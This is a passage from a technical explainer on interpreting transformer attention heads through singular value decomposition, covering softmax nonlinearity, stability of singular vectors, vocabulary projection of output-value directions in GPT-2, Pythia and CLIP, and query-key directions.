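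Any way of writing a matrix as a sum has this additivity, whether or not the terms are orthogonal, so additivity is no evidence that the SVD has found the right pieces. For example, the previous section also split the small head by its internal coordinates, into a term that writes $(0,1,3)$ and a term that writes $(0,-1,3)$. For the input $(1,1,0)$, the two terms add up to $(0,0,6)$, and deleting either one leaves the other intact. But their squared lengths don't add up: each term has a squared length of 10, while their sum has a squared length of 36.

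### Attention weights are not additive

Scores are also additive, but the softmax applied to them is not linear. Suppose a destination token can attend to two source tokens, and two QK directions each add 2 to the first source token's score (after the division by 8), while the second's score stays at 0.

| Directions present | Score | Odds against the rival | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 0.982 |
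| One | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |

Removing one direction lowers the weight by 0.101, and removing the other as well lowers it by a further 0.381, nearly four times as much. The total drop is 0.48, although a researcher who removed each direction separately would see a drop of about 0.10 each time and might expect a total of 0.20.

The pattern reverses if the rival has a score of 4. The weight falls from 0.500 to 0.119 and then to 0.018, so the first removal causes most of the drop. A QK direction therefore has no fixed effect on attention weights, even when its contribution to the score is fixed. Its effect on the odds does stay constant, because each direction multiplies them by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in both cases. The effect of a QK direction is therefore better measured in scores or log odds than in attention weights.

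Since only differences between scores matter, *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) subtracts the average score over source tokens from each destination token's scores. The same correction works for a single direction. If a direction adds 7 to one source token's score and 5 to all the others, only the extra 2 matters.

The structure of the scores can also look quite different after the softmax. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) studies the table of scores between all the tokens in a text and shows that its singular values do not determine how many singular values of the attention table remain above zero in the limit. Two tokens are enough to see why. Ignore the rule against looking ahead, and consider these two score tables:

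$$\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both tables have singular values 8 and 0. The softmax turns the first into a table with 0.5 in every entry, so both tokens attend in the same way and the singular values are 1 and 0. It turns the second into almost exactly the identity matrix, whose singular values are 1 and 1. These are tables for a particular text, not QK weight matrices, but a QK matrix affects attention only through such tables.

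Ahmad and colleagues make an exception for this coupling in their masking experiments. When they reduce an OV direction's response to the original prompt, they fill in its response to an altered prompt. They don't do this for QK directions because, they argue, a single softmax normalises all the scores, so the two sets would interfere.

### When singular values are close

For a direction to be a definite object that researchers can name and study, the matrix has to determine it. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) gives the general rule: a singular value that occurs once fixes its singular vector up to sign, while a repeated one fixes only the space that its singular vectors span. To see what goes wrong, suppose $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$ and rotate both pairs of vectors by the same angle $\varphi$:

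$$u_1' = \cos\varphi\, u_1 + \sin\varphi\, u_2, \qquad u_2' = -\sin\varphi\, u_1 + \cos\varphi\, u_2,$$

with $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ defined in the same way. The rotation cancels in the sum, so

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = u_1' v_1'^\top + u_2' v_2'^\top .$$

Every angle gives a valid SVD, and nothing in the matrix favours one over another. *σ-PCA* (2023) calls this a rotational indeterminacy.

Trained weights rarely contain two exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. Compare these two matrices:

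$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors of $A$ lie along the coordinate axes. The difference $E = \hat A - A$ has spectral norm 0.01, about 1% of the norm of $A$. Since $\hat A$ is symmetric, its singular vectors are rotated from the axes by an angle $\theta$ satisfying $\tan 2\theta = 2(0.01)/(1.01 - 1) = 2$, which gives $\theta \approx 32$ degrees. Yet the two matrices give almost the same outputs. For the input $(1,0)$, $A$ returns $(1.01, 0)$ and $\hat A$ returns $(1.01, 0.01)$. If $A$ were a head's OV matrix, a change too small to matter for the head's behaviour could noticeably change the "direction 1" that a researcher tries to interpret.

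A theorem that Wedin published in 1972 limits how far the vectors can turn. In the form given by Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, it implies for the largest singular value that

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert E \rVert_2}{\hat\sigma_1 - \sigma_2},$$

where $\hat\sigma_1$ belongs to the changed matrix and $\sigma_2$ to the original, provided that the denominator is positive. Here $\hat\sigma_1$ is about 1.016, so the bound is $0.01/0.016 \approx 0.62$, or 38 degrees, not far above the actual 32.

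This formula requires the singular values of the changed matrix, which may not be available. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives a bound that uses only the original gap. For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, such as $A$, the bound is $2\lVert E \rVert_2$ divided by the distance from $\sigma_k$ to its nearest neighbour. In the example the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because a sine can't exceed 1. If the singular values were 2 and 1, the same change would turn the vectors by only 0.6 degrees, and the bound would be 1.1 degrees.

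These are worst-case bounds, and a perturbation often turns the singular vectors by less. Adding 0.01 to both diagonal entries of $A$ is a change of the same size, but it doesn't turn them at all. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound can be loose or even vacuous for random noise, and derives sharper bounds. A small gap therefore means only that a direction may be unstable.

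These gaps matter because a direction might not survive a slightly different training run, or a little more training. In a finished model the weights are fixed, and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are far too small to cause trouble at gaps of this size. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies Wedin's theorem to a weight matrix before and after one training step. If another step would turn two directions into mixtures of each other, a detailed interpretation of either one is hard to defend.

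This objection came up in an online discussion of an early attempt to interpret the OV directions of GPT-2 medium. A commenter pointed out that many singular values in the published plot seemed very close together, nearly all of them about 10 or about 0. If so, only the space the directions span would be well defined. The reply was that the plot was misleading because it included the drop to zero after the 64th value. With the plot cut off there, the values were reasonably spaced on a log scale, falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

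The reply is more convincing for the largest singular values than for the smallest, because Wedin's theorem depends on the absolute gaps between values, not their ratios. If the values fall evenly on a log scale from 10 to 0.6, for example, with each about 4% smaller than the one before, the gap is 0.44 at the top but only about 0.03 at the bottom. If the matrix then changes by 0.1 in spectral norm, which is 1% of its largest singular value, Wedin's bound implies that direction 1 turns by at most about 17 degrees. Near the bottom, the change is several times larger than the gap, so the theorem doesn't limit how far those directions can turn.

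A researcher can instead treat directions with close singular values as a block. Cai and Zhang show that the stability of the space spanned by several consecutive singular vectors depends on the gaps between singular values at the two ends of the block, not on the gaps inside it. For a block of three, the claim would be that the head reads this three-dimensional space, which is less specific but more likely to be true.

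### The two ends of a direction

Even when all the singular values differ, the SVD does not determine the signs of the singular vectors. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, since $(-u_k)(-v_k)^\top = u_k v_k^\top$. *SVD-ViT* (2026), which feeds singular vectors into an image model, warns that the sign a computer returns can depend on the software and on rounding errors. Two researchers with the same weights could therefore get opposite, equally valid signs for the same direction.

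Each singular direction has two ends, and which one is called positive is arbitrary. If a residual vector has a positive activation on an OV direction, the head writes along $v_k$ and raises the logits of tokens whose unembedding columns point that way. If the activation is negative, the head writes along $-v_k$, lowering the logits of those tokens and raising others. Inputs at the two ends can have quite different content. Ahmad and colleagues describe a direction in head 9.6 on which names have an average activation of about $+3.5$ and action words such as "went" and "gave" about $-4.4$. Flipping the signs would still leave names and action words at opposite ends. A direction in GPT-2 medium has words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other.

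Sharing a direction this way works best for things that rarely occur together, because they cancel when they do. A list of the tokens at one end therefore leaves out what the direction represents at the other end.

A QK direction raises the attention score when its query and key components have the same sign, so a single direction can hold two matching rules, one for positive components and one for negative. For example, it could make one kind of word attend to names and a completely different kind attend to punctuation, if the components are both positive for the first pair and both negative for the second.

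### Activations can rise and fall together

Orthogonality is a fact about directions. Statistical independence is a fact about data: two activations are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the residual vectors that reach a head, which records how their coordinates vary together over many texts. The covariance of two activations is then

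$$\mathrm{Cov}(x \cdot u_k,\; x \cdot u_l) = u_k^\top C\, u_l .$$

This can be far from zero when $u_k^\top u_l = 0$, and the SVD of a weight matrix does not depend on $C$. Suppose half the inputs to the small head are $(1,0,0)$ and half are $(0,0,1)$. Both directions have an activation of 0.71 on the first kind of input and zero on the second, so the two activations are perfectly correlated even though the reading directions are orthogonal. On this data the head only writes $(0,1,3)$ when it reads $(1,0,0)$, but the SVD still splits this single operation into two directions.

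Activations on two of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues describe in head 9.6 are probably correlated on text that contains names. Names have high activations both on the direction that separates them from action words and on a second direction, which the paper interprets as measuring how salient a name is. "Kevin", for instance, reaches 5.22 on the second direction at its first mention.

Principal component analysis uses the eigenvectors of $C$, which produce uncorrelated activations. These eigenvectors generally differ from a head's singular vectors, and uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other. Suppose exactly one of two activations is nonzero at any time, and it is positive as often as negative. Their correlation is zero, but if one is nonzero, the other must be zero.

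Layer normalisation also makes activations depend on one another. Once its fixed parts are folded into the weights, the normalised vector has a squared length of 768 in GPT-2 small. If one activation is 25, its square is 625, so the squares of all the others can add up to at most 143.

### Separate functions

Two directions can have separate functions even if their activations are correlated. A direction has its own function if the rest of the model uses its contribution for one identifiable purpose. The weight matrix of a single head isn't enough to determine this.

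For example, suppose the small head's first input coordinate marks female names and its second marks male names. We can describe the head as writing $(0,1,3)$ for female names and $(0,-1,3)$ for male names. In the SVD description, direction 1 reads "a name of either kind" and writes $(0,0,1)$, while direction 2 reads "female rather than male" and writes $(0,1,0)$. Both descriptions give the same matrix. If later layers use the last output coordinate to recognise names and the middle one to choose between "he" and "she", the SVD description is more useful. If a later head instead uses $(0,1,3)$ as a signal for female names, the first description is better.

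Suppose each of a head's jobs reads one feature and writes one output vector, with a certain strength. The SVD recovers these jobs exactly if the features are orthogonal to each other, the outputs are orthogonal to each other, and the strengths all differ. If two strengths are equal, the matrix doesn't determine their directions. If the features or the outputs overlap, the singular directions are mixtures, as in the example with names.

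Franco and colleagues find it surprising that any singular vector should match a feature, and more surprising that several should, because the features would then have to be nearly orthogonal. They prove that this alignment occurs under certain conditions and test its predicted consequences in GPT-2 and Pythia. They therefore treat alignment as a hypothesis about a model rather than a property of the decomposition.

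*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) accepts the SVD as a meaningful way to divide a matrix, but argues that it can't identify mechanisms in superposition, where there may be more features than dimensions. It also notes that the SVD covers one layer at a time, while a mechanism may span several.

Other methods give up orthogonality in order to look for functions directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a matrix into more rank-one pieces than its rank, choosing pieces whose parts have similar effects on the rest of the model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds a measure of when each piece matters. In row-vector notation, with $r_c$ the vector that piece $c$ reads and $w_c$ the vector it writes, the output at a token is approximately

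$$\sum_c g_c(X)\,(x \cdot r_c)\, w_c^\top ,$$

where $g_c(X)$ depends on the text $X$ and is zero when the piece plays no part in the computation at that token. A singular direction has nothing like $g_c$. It adds its term whenever its activation is nonzero, whether or not the rest of the model makes any use of it.

### Orthogonality comes from the method

Even an untrained head can have singular directions that are orthogonal, additive and uniquely identified. If we fill $W_V$ and $W_O$ with random numbers, the SVD of their product still gives 64 orthonormal reading directions and 64 orthonormal writing directions, and their contributions add up exactly. The singular values will almost certainly all differ, so the directions are unique up to sign.

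Orthogonality also depends on the scale of the coordinates. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles, but if we double the first coordinate they become $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which are 53 degrees apart. Folding layer normalisation into the weights rescales the coordinates in the same way, so it changes a head's singular directions even though the model computes exactly what it did before.

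The SVD returns orthogonal singular directions for any matrix, so we learn nothing about a particular head from finding that its directions are orthogonal. We would learn something about a trained head if its directions matched features of the text, or if changing one of them altered a single behaviour, because we have no reason to expect either from a random matrix.

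## Output-value directions and what a head writes

The most direct way to look for a match between a head's directions and features of text is vocabulary projection, which turns each writing direction into a list of tokens. An OV direction adds a multiple of $v_k$ to the residual stream, and the model's last step compares the stream with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing $v_k$ alone with those vectors shows which tokens' scores the direction raises or lowers.

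### From a direction to a list of tokens

Let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix and $w_t$ its column for token $t$. The product

$$v_k^\top W_U$$

is a row of about 50,000 numbers in GPT-2, one inner product $v_k \cdot w_t$ per token. A researcher sorts them and reads the ten or twenty tokens at the top. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the tokens at the bottom deserve the same attention.

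We can use the small head from the earlier sections as an example, with a vocabulary of four tokens. Its first direction writes $(0,0,1)$ and its second writes $(0,1,0)$.

| Token | Unembedding column | Score on direction 1 | Score on direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fire" | $(0,2,1)$ | 1 | 2 |
| "flame" | $(0,1.5,1)$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| "ice" | $(0,-2,1)$ | 1 | −2 |
| "the" | $(0,0,3)$ | 3 | 0 |

Direction 2 has "fire" and "flame" at one end and "ice" at the other. Direction 1 separates "the" from everything else.

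These scores don't depend on any text, but the effect on a real prediction does. If $a_k$ is the activation of the direction, averaged over source tokens with the attention weights, the direction adds

$$\sigma_k\, a_k\, (v_k \cdot w_t)$$

to the logit of token $t$, apart from the final layer normalisation. When the head reads $(1,0,0)$, it writes one unit along direction 2, which adds 2 to "fire" and subtracts 2 from "ice". When it reads $(0,1,0)$, the activation is negative and the same direction adds 2 to "ice" and subtracts 2 from "fire".

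A careful analyst folds the final normalisation's learned scaling into $W_U$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the scores but not their order.

### Reading directions

To find which tokens would activate the reading direction $u_k$, an analyst can take the inner product of $u_k$ with each token's embedding, the vector that the model puts into the residual stream at the start. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the token lists for the reading and writing directions are computed from the same set of vectors. Other models may need a separate matrix for each direction.

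Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, give a more general justification. Let $E$ be a matrix with one column per token, and let $E'$ be any matrix for which $EE'$ is the identity. Then

$$x \cdot u_k = (xE)(E' u_k).$$

The first factor scores the residual vector against every token, and the second gives each token a weight. This holds for any residual vector, not only for a raw embedding. People read only the top few of the 50,000 weights, and Dar and colleagues found that with the pseudoinverse, the obvious choice for $E'$, these represent the full vector badly. The transpose of $E$ did better in GPT-2 medium, so they used it, although $EE^\top$ is not exactly the identity. Each weight is then the inner product of $u_k$ with a token's embedding.

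In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) refines the reading side by applying the layer's normalisation to the embeddings before comparing them with $u_k$, because a head reads the stream after layer normalisation. He leaves the embeddings unnormalised when comparing them with $v_k$, because the head writes directly into the stream.

Dar and colleagues split an OV matrix by the head's internal coordinates rather than by SVD, pairing each column of $W_V$ with the matching row of $W_O$. Those coordinates can change without changing what the model computes, so the singular directions are better-defined things to make lists from.

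### What the lists contain

Two researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, combined the SVD with vocabulary projection in 2022. They worked mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Their clearest examples come from layer 22, near the end of the model.

| Head | Overall topic | Individual writing directions |
|---|---|---|
| 22.10 | Reading, writing and media | 2: writing; 3 and 4: recordings; 5 and 6: journals, newspapers and reading; 7: social media, especially Twitter |
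| 22.15 | Organisations and groups | 2: playing; 3: musicians, theatre and film-makers; 5: organisations and teams |
| 22.8 | Countries, cities and other places | One direction is about computer operating systems instead |
| 22.3 | None | Cold, rain, killing and the undead, animals, fire and ice |

The first two heads fit a pattern the researchers often saw, in which a head covers a broad subject and each direction covers one part of it. Head 19.5, for example, has separate directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Head 22.3 is more interesting for the question of whether a head has one job, because its lists are each clear but mostly unrelated. The method works less well on head 22.2, where a few directions list punctuation and others have no visible theme.

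The two ends of a direction usually belonged to the same broad subject, but were only sometimes opposites, such as fire and ice. The method worked much worse on QK matrices, possibly because these match tokens more by grammar or position than by meaning.

As a control, the researchers made the same lists from matrices of random numbers and found no themes. This shows that not every direction gives a plausible list, but it leaves open whether the SVD picks out the right directions within a head. If head 22.10 writes to a 64-dimensional space full of words about media, many other directions in that space might also give readable lists. Rotating the writing directions at random within the head's own space would be a stricter control.

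Molina listed tokens that each direction reads and writes in three layers of GPT-2 small. He could interpret nine of the twelve heads in the last layer. Head 11.3 deals with jobs and industries. One of its directions reads "Dairy" and "farm" and writes "USDA" and "cows", and another reads "trading" and "shoppers" and writes "Sales" and "retailers". In head 11.11, the two lists for each direction are nearly the same. "Burning" is in both lists for one direction, and "smoke" is in both for another. Other heads cover places, surnames, punctuation or gendered words.

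The reading lists are often less coherent than the writing lists. In head 11.2, the first direction writes "Adelaide", "Edmonton" and "Calgary", but its top reading tokens are "orpor", "rul" and "Bolivia". In other cases, the two lists are related by something other than a shared topic. A direction in head 11.4 has "ISTORY" at the top of its reading list, and its writing list is the letter H. This direction might complete a fragment, but the writing list alone wouldn't show that.

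### The counts are for MLPs

The Conjecture work reported that about 70–80% of the singular directions of MLP weight matrices were interpretable when projected to the vocabulary. For attention heads, the evidence came from inspecting examples.

The researchers first labelled MLP directions by hand, reading the token lists for the top 40 directions of the input matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLPs. Reading these 960 lists took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They did not attempt the same for the attention heads, where labelling 50 directions per head would have meant reading 19,200 lists over about 100 hours.

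They then automated the labelling with GPT-3. They first prompted it to name a theme that the words had in common, or say that they had none. They then prompted it to check the proposed theme, and counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps. They applied this method to the top 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of interpretable directions rose from around 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

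In the hand labels, the first direction and the later ones were less interpretable than those in between, while GPT-3 labeled a roughly constant share as interpretable across all 30. The researchers called this a major inconsistency. GPT-3's labels also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. With too many positive examples, it produced themes for meaningless lists, and with too many negative ones, it found no themes at all. The second prompt reduced the false themes but didn't eliminate them. These percentages are therefore rough even for MLPs, and they are not a reliable guide to heads, whose lists seemed to deteriorate sooner as the singular values got smaller.

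### The first direction and common words

The direction with the largest singular value is usually the least informative to read. In GPT-2 medium, the tokens at one end are nearly always the most frequent in the vocabulary, and those at the other end are the least frequent. Molina's lists for GPT-2 small look similar. In eleven of the twelve last-layer heads, the first writing direction has strings such as "DragonMagazine" or "cloneembedreportprint" at the top.

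Part of this comes from ranking tokens by inner product, which depends on the length of a token's vector as well as its angle to $v_k$. Length varies with how common the token is. Molina found that "in", "at" and "on" have some of the shortest vectors in GPT-2 small, while "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" have some of the longest. A rare string can therefore reach the top of a list even if its vector isn't very closely aligned with the direction. His rule for choosing signs adds to the effect, because he shows whichever end has the largest inner product with any token. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores length, would remove this bias.

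The frequency direction may still change predictions substantially, since it raises the scores of all common words, lowers those of all rare ones, and has the largest singular value in the head. When Molina passed common nouns through the heads of the last layer, the largest outputs mostly came from heads that promoted tokens such as "the" and "and", rather than heads that preserved the noun's meaning.

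### Why early layers give poor lists

The lists are harder to interpret in earlier layers. In GPT-2 medium, the Conjecture researchers found the clearest themes in roughly layers 15 to 22, while at about layer 5 most directions had no clear theme. The readable lists in early layers were often about form, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers, punctuation or pieces of words. In GPT-2 small, Molina found no interpretable head in layer 0 and only one in layer 5, head 5.10, whose terms came from politics and chemistry.

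He also passed the 100 most common English nouns through each head's OV matrix, added the output to the original embedding, and looked up the tokens nearest to the sum. In layer 0, most heads returned the word that went in, so "time" gave "time" and "Time". This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the sum includes the original embedding, so the same word could come back simply because the head changed it very little.

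Projecting a head's writing direction onto the vocabulary correctly gives its direct effect on the logits, up to the final normalisation, for a head in any layer. No layer overwrites the residual stream, so whatever head 2.5 writes is still a term in the sum that reaches the unembedding. A common objection to vocabulary projection is that it assumes all layers use the output vocabulary's coordinates, but the direct effect doesn't depend on that assumption. However, the direct effect may be a negligible part of what an early head does, because dozens of later components also read its output and write something else in response.

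In the "Mary and John" task, for example, the S-inhibition heads write a signal that steers the attention of the name movers, which read it through their QK matrices. If we projected this signal to the vocabulary, some tokens would always rank highest, but they could be unrelated to the signal's purpose. The best description of such a direction would name the later heads that read it.

The assumption is stronger for reading directions. A list made with token embeddings shows which tokens would activate $u_k$ if the residual stream contained only those embeddings. In the first layer, the stream contains little besides token embeddings and position information. By layer 8, it also contains the output of every earlier component, and $u_k$ may respond to a signal that resembles no token embedding, such as one indicating that a name has occurred before.

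A meaningless list of tokens for a direction in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the direction does nothing meaningful, because the direction could have a clear function inside the model with no counterpart in the vocabulary.

### How much of a direction a list captures

The Conjecture researchers also ran the projection in reverse to search a model for directions on a given subject. They converted a set of query words into a residual vector and ranked the singular vectors by their cosine similarity to it. The pseudoinverse of the unembedding worked better for this conversion than the ordinary embedding. A query of words about fire returned the fire direction, along with directions about ice and rain that had strongly negative similarities.

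They accepted any match with a cosine of at least 0.15. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so 0.15 is well above what chance would give. It is still a loose match, because at that cosine the query accounts for only about 2% of the direction's squared length. Even when the query consisted of a direction's own top tokens, the cosine was only about 0.5, which means the query captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

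Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, try to improve on top-token lists. They study CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space, so that a photograph lands near a description of it. Its image half is a transformer that processes patches of an image in place of words. They take the OV matrices from the last four layers of a version with 24 layers, which gives 4,096 singular directions. They project each writing direction into the shared space with the model's own final matrix, after which they can compare it with the CLIP embedding of any phrase. (To align images with text, they also subtract an average computed from real images.)

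The phrases come from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. Simply taking the nearest few has a drawback. A direction for "a red apple" might be nearest to several phrases about apples, and the list would omit the colour. Gentile and colleagues instead build up a description one phrase at a time. If $r$ is the part of the direction not yet explained and $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far, they next choose the phrase $c$ with the highest value of

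$$r \cdot c \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} c \cdot s .$$

The first term rewards phrases that explain what is left. The second rewards phrases similar to those already chosen, which keeps the description on one subject. The first choice uses only the first term. After each choice, they recompute the weights of all chosen phrases, allowing no negative weights, and repeat. They mostly use five phrases and $\lambda = 0.3$.

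The first direction in head 23.8 matches "pink red" with weight 0.31, then "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background" with weights from 0.16 to 0.14. A direction in head 20.4 matches "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". None of these five phrases is a good name alone, but together they suggest that the direction represents pairs. The very long list of phrases also produces strange matches, such as "nanotherapeutics" and "vodka luges" for a reading direction that the paper labels "glass".

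Gentile and colleagues score each description on fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one rebuilt from the phrases. Coherence is GPT-5-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the phrases belong together. Taking the nearest phrases gives coherent descriptions with low fidelity, and using 50 phrases instead of five barely raises the fidelity. Dropping the second term of the formula gives high fidelity but phrases on unrelated subjects. Gentile and colleagues' own method scores between these two on both measures.

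No method rebuilt every direction accurately, even with 50 phrases. The paper suggests that some directions carry only noise. Another possibility is that they carry visual information that ConceptNet has no phrase for. Both scores fell going back from layer 23 to layer 20, and reading directions had slightly lower fidelity than writing directions, as one would expect if the final projection suits the last layer best.

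To check whether the missing part matters, they replaced the singular vectors in the last layer with the rebuilt versions. Image classification accuracy hardly changed on four datasets. This supports the descriptions as a whole, but it can't confirm any particular one, since errors in a few directions might have little effect on classification.

For a more independent check, the researchers trained CLIP further on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, so they knew in advance what subject the new directions should relate to. They then decomposed the change in each OV matrix. GPT-5-mini judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the subject of the training. The flower model's directions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower", and the pet model's included "english bulldog".

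### Comparing the lists with what the directions do

A list of related tokens is evidence only about the geometry of the weights. Testing whether the model uses the direction for that subject requires running the model, because the activation could be close to zero on every relevant text.

The Conjecture researchers did so by deleting the fire direction from head 22.3. The edit needs no training, only a subtraction from the OV matrix:

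$$M \;\to\; M - \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log probability of "fire" considerably more than deleting other directions in the same head, and deleting a direction about ice raised it. The effect was specific but small. They argue that removing one direction from one component rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, because many components contribute to the same prediction.

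Part of this result follows from the choice of direction. Deleting direction $k$ removes $\sigma_k a_k (v_k \cdot w_t)$ from the logit of "fire", and the direction was chosen to have a large $v_k \cdot w_t$. The result also shows, through $a_k$, that the direction was active on this prompt, with the sign that promotes "fire" over "ice". This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it covers only one direction in one of the last layers, where a head's direct effect on the logits is most likely to outweigh its indirect effects through later layers.

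Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, prompts that contain a false statement and then ask for the fact. In one example, the false statement is that Australians' official language is Indonesian, and the model has to complete a second sentence about the same fact. For each kind of answer, they measured how strongly each head favours the false answer or the true one. They then made token lists from the singular directions of six Pythia heads.

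| Pythia head | Measured effect | Content of its lists |
|---|---|---|
| 20.18 | Favours the true answer, mainly outside the organisation category | Locations and languages |
| 21.7 | Favours the true answer, for organisations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| 24.5 | Favours the false answer for locations and the true one for languages | Places in English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| 15.17 | Favours the false answer in every category | Mostly grammatical, no clear subject |
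| 19.31 | Favours the false answer, outside the organisation category | Some US geography, also "aluminum" and "algae" |
| 16.17 | Favours the false answer, for organisations | Hard to interpret, no geography |

Head 20.18's lists clearly match the questions on which it matters. Head 21.7 matters for questions about organisations, although its lists would lead a reader to expect questions about food. Campregher and colleagues note that it contributes much less than 20.18, so its effect on organisations may be a side effect of some other function. Their prompts contain few questions about food or clothing that could reveal that function.

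Head 24.5 shows a different limitation. Its token list has a clear and relevant subject, yet the head pushes towards the false answer for one kind of question and the true answer for another. The list shows which logits a direction can move, but whether the direction raises or lowers them depends on the activation. A list of place names could therefore come from a head that promotes places or one that suppresses them. Heads that favour the true answer can also work by suppression. When the prompt began with the correct fact instead of the falsehood, strengthening such heads tenfold reduced GPT-2's share of correct answers to under 70%.

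The CLIP study has the strongest evidence that names can predict effects, because it used the names to decide what to edit and compared the results with random edits. One test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a seabird on land. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each of the 4,096 descriptions related to backgrounds or locations, and Gentile and colleagues set the singular value to zero for every direction whose description scored 3 or more out of 5. In a second test, they made smaller changes, scaling each singular value up or down according to how relevant its description was to a classification task.

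| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Random edits | Edits chosen by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all images | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Flower species | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft models | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate. Deleting the selected directions raised accuracy on this group by nearly 23 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by about 3. An earlier method that names and removes whole heads reached 68.0%, so most of the gain was available without splitting heads. The other three gains are in the expected direction, but each is a point or less, so they add little evidence.

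A third test was less successful. Gentile and colleagues looked for directions related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, and removed or reversed them so that an unsafe query would retrieve the safe counterpart of an image or caption. The share of unsafe text queries with the right image among the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the corresponding share for unsafe image queries rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose from a different starting point, reaches 46.3% and 62.3%. One likely reason for the small change is that the edits affected only the image half of CLIP, so unsafe text queries still passed through an unchanged text encoder.

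## Query-key directions and where a head looks

Token lists describe many output-value (OV) directions, at least in late layers. They have been much less useful for query-key (QK) matrices, which produce attention scores instead of writing to the residual stream. A QK direction compares two tokens, so to understand it a researcher has to find which pairs of tokens it matches.

### A test on two tokens

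Direction $k$ adds $\sigma_k (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the score between destination token $i$ and source token $j$. Suppose its singular value is 4, and three source tokens, "Mary", "John" and "store", have components of 4, 2 and −1 along $v_k$. The table shows how much the direction adds to each score, after the division by 8, for three possible destination tokens.

| Destination component along $u_k$ | "Mary" | "John" | "store" |
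|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the direction raises the attention score of "Mary" by 3 relative to "John", which multiplies the odds by about 20. In the second row it has no effect, although "Mary" still has a large component along $v_k$. The direction therefore works roughly like an "and" that requires one property of the destination token and another of the source token. The requirement is soft because the term is a product, so a large component on one side can make up for a small one on the other.

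The destination token's component determines how strong the preference is and whether it is reversed. The source tokens' scores therefore follow the same order for every destination token with a positive component, and the reverse order when the component is negative. A head with only one QK direction can produce only these two orderings, so a head that attends to many different places depending on the destination token needs several directions.

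### Why token lists work poorly here

The Conjecture researchers who made token lists for GPT-2's OV directions suggested that the method works less well on QK matrices because QK processing is mostly syntactic, while OV processing is more semantic. For example, an induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. It does this for any current token, so a list of the vocabulary items closest to one of its directions could look meaningless even if the head worked perfectly.

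There are other reasons to expect poor token lists for $u_k$ and $v_k$. The head only reads along these directions, and token lists for such directions are less reliable in later layers, where the residual stream also carries signals that resemble no word. A token list also can't show a preference for a position.

The failure of the lists is therefore weak evidence that QK directions are syntactic, and at least one head seems to match by meaning. Franco and Crovella examined the key side of head 9.9, a name mover. They took the 12 directions that the head used most often and projected each token's residual vector onto the span of their $v_k$. The projections were clearly longer for names than for other tokens. Unlike a token list, this comparison is based on the vectors that actually reach layer 9. However, the result covers the 12 directions together and doesn't identify a meaning for each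 one.

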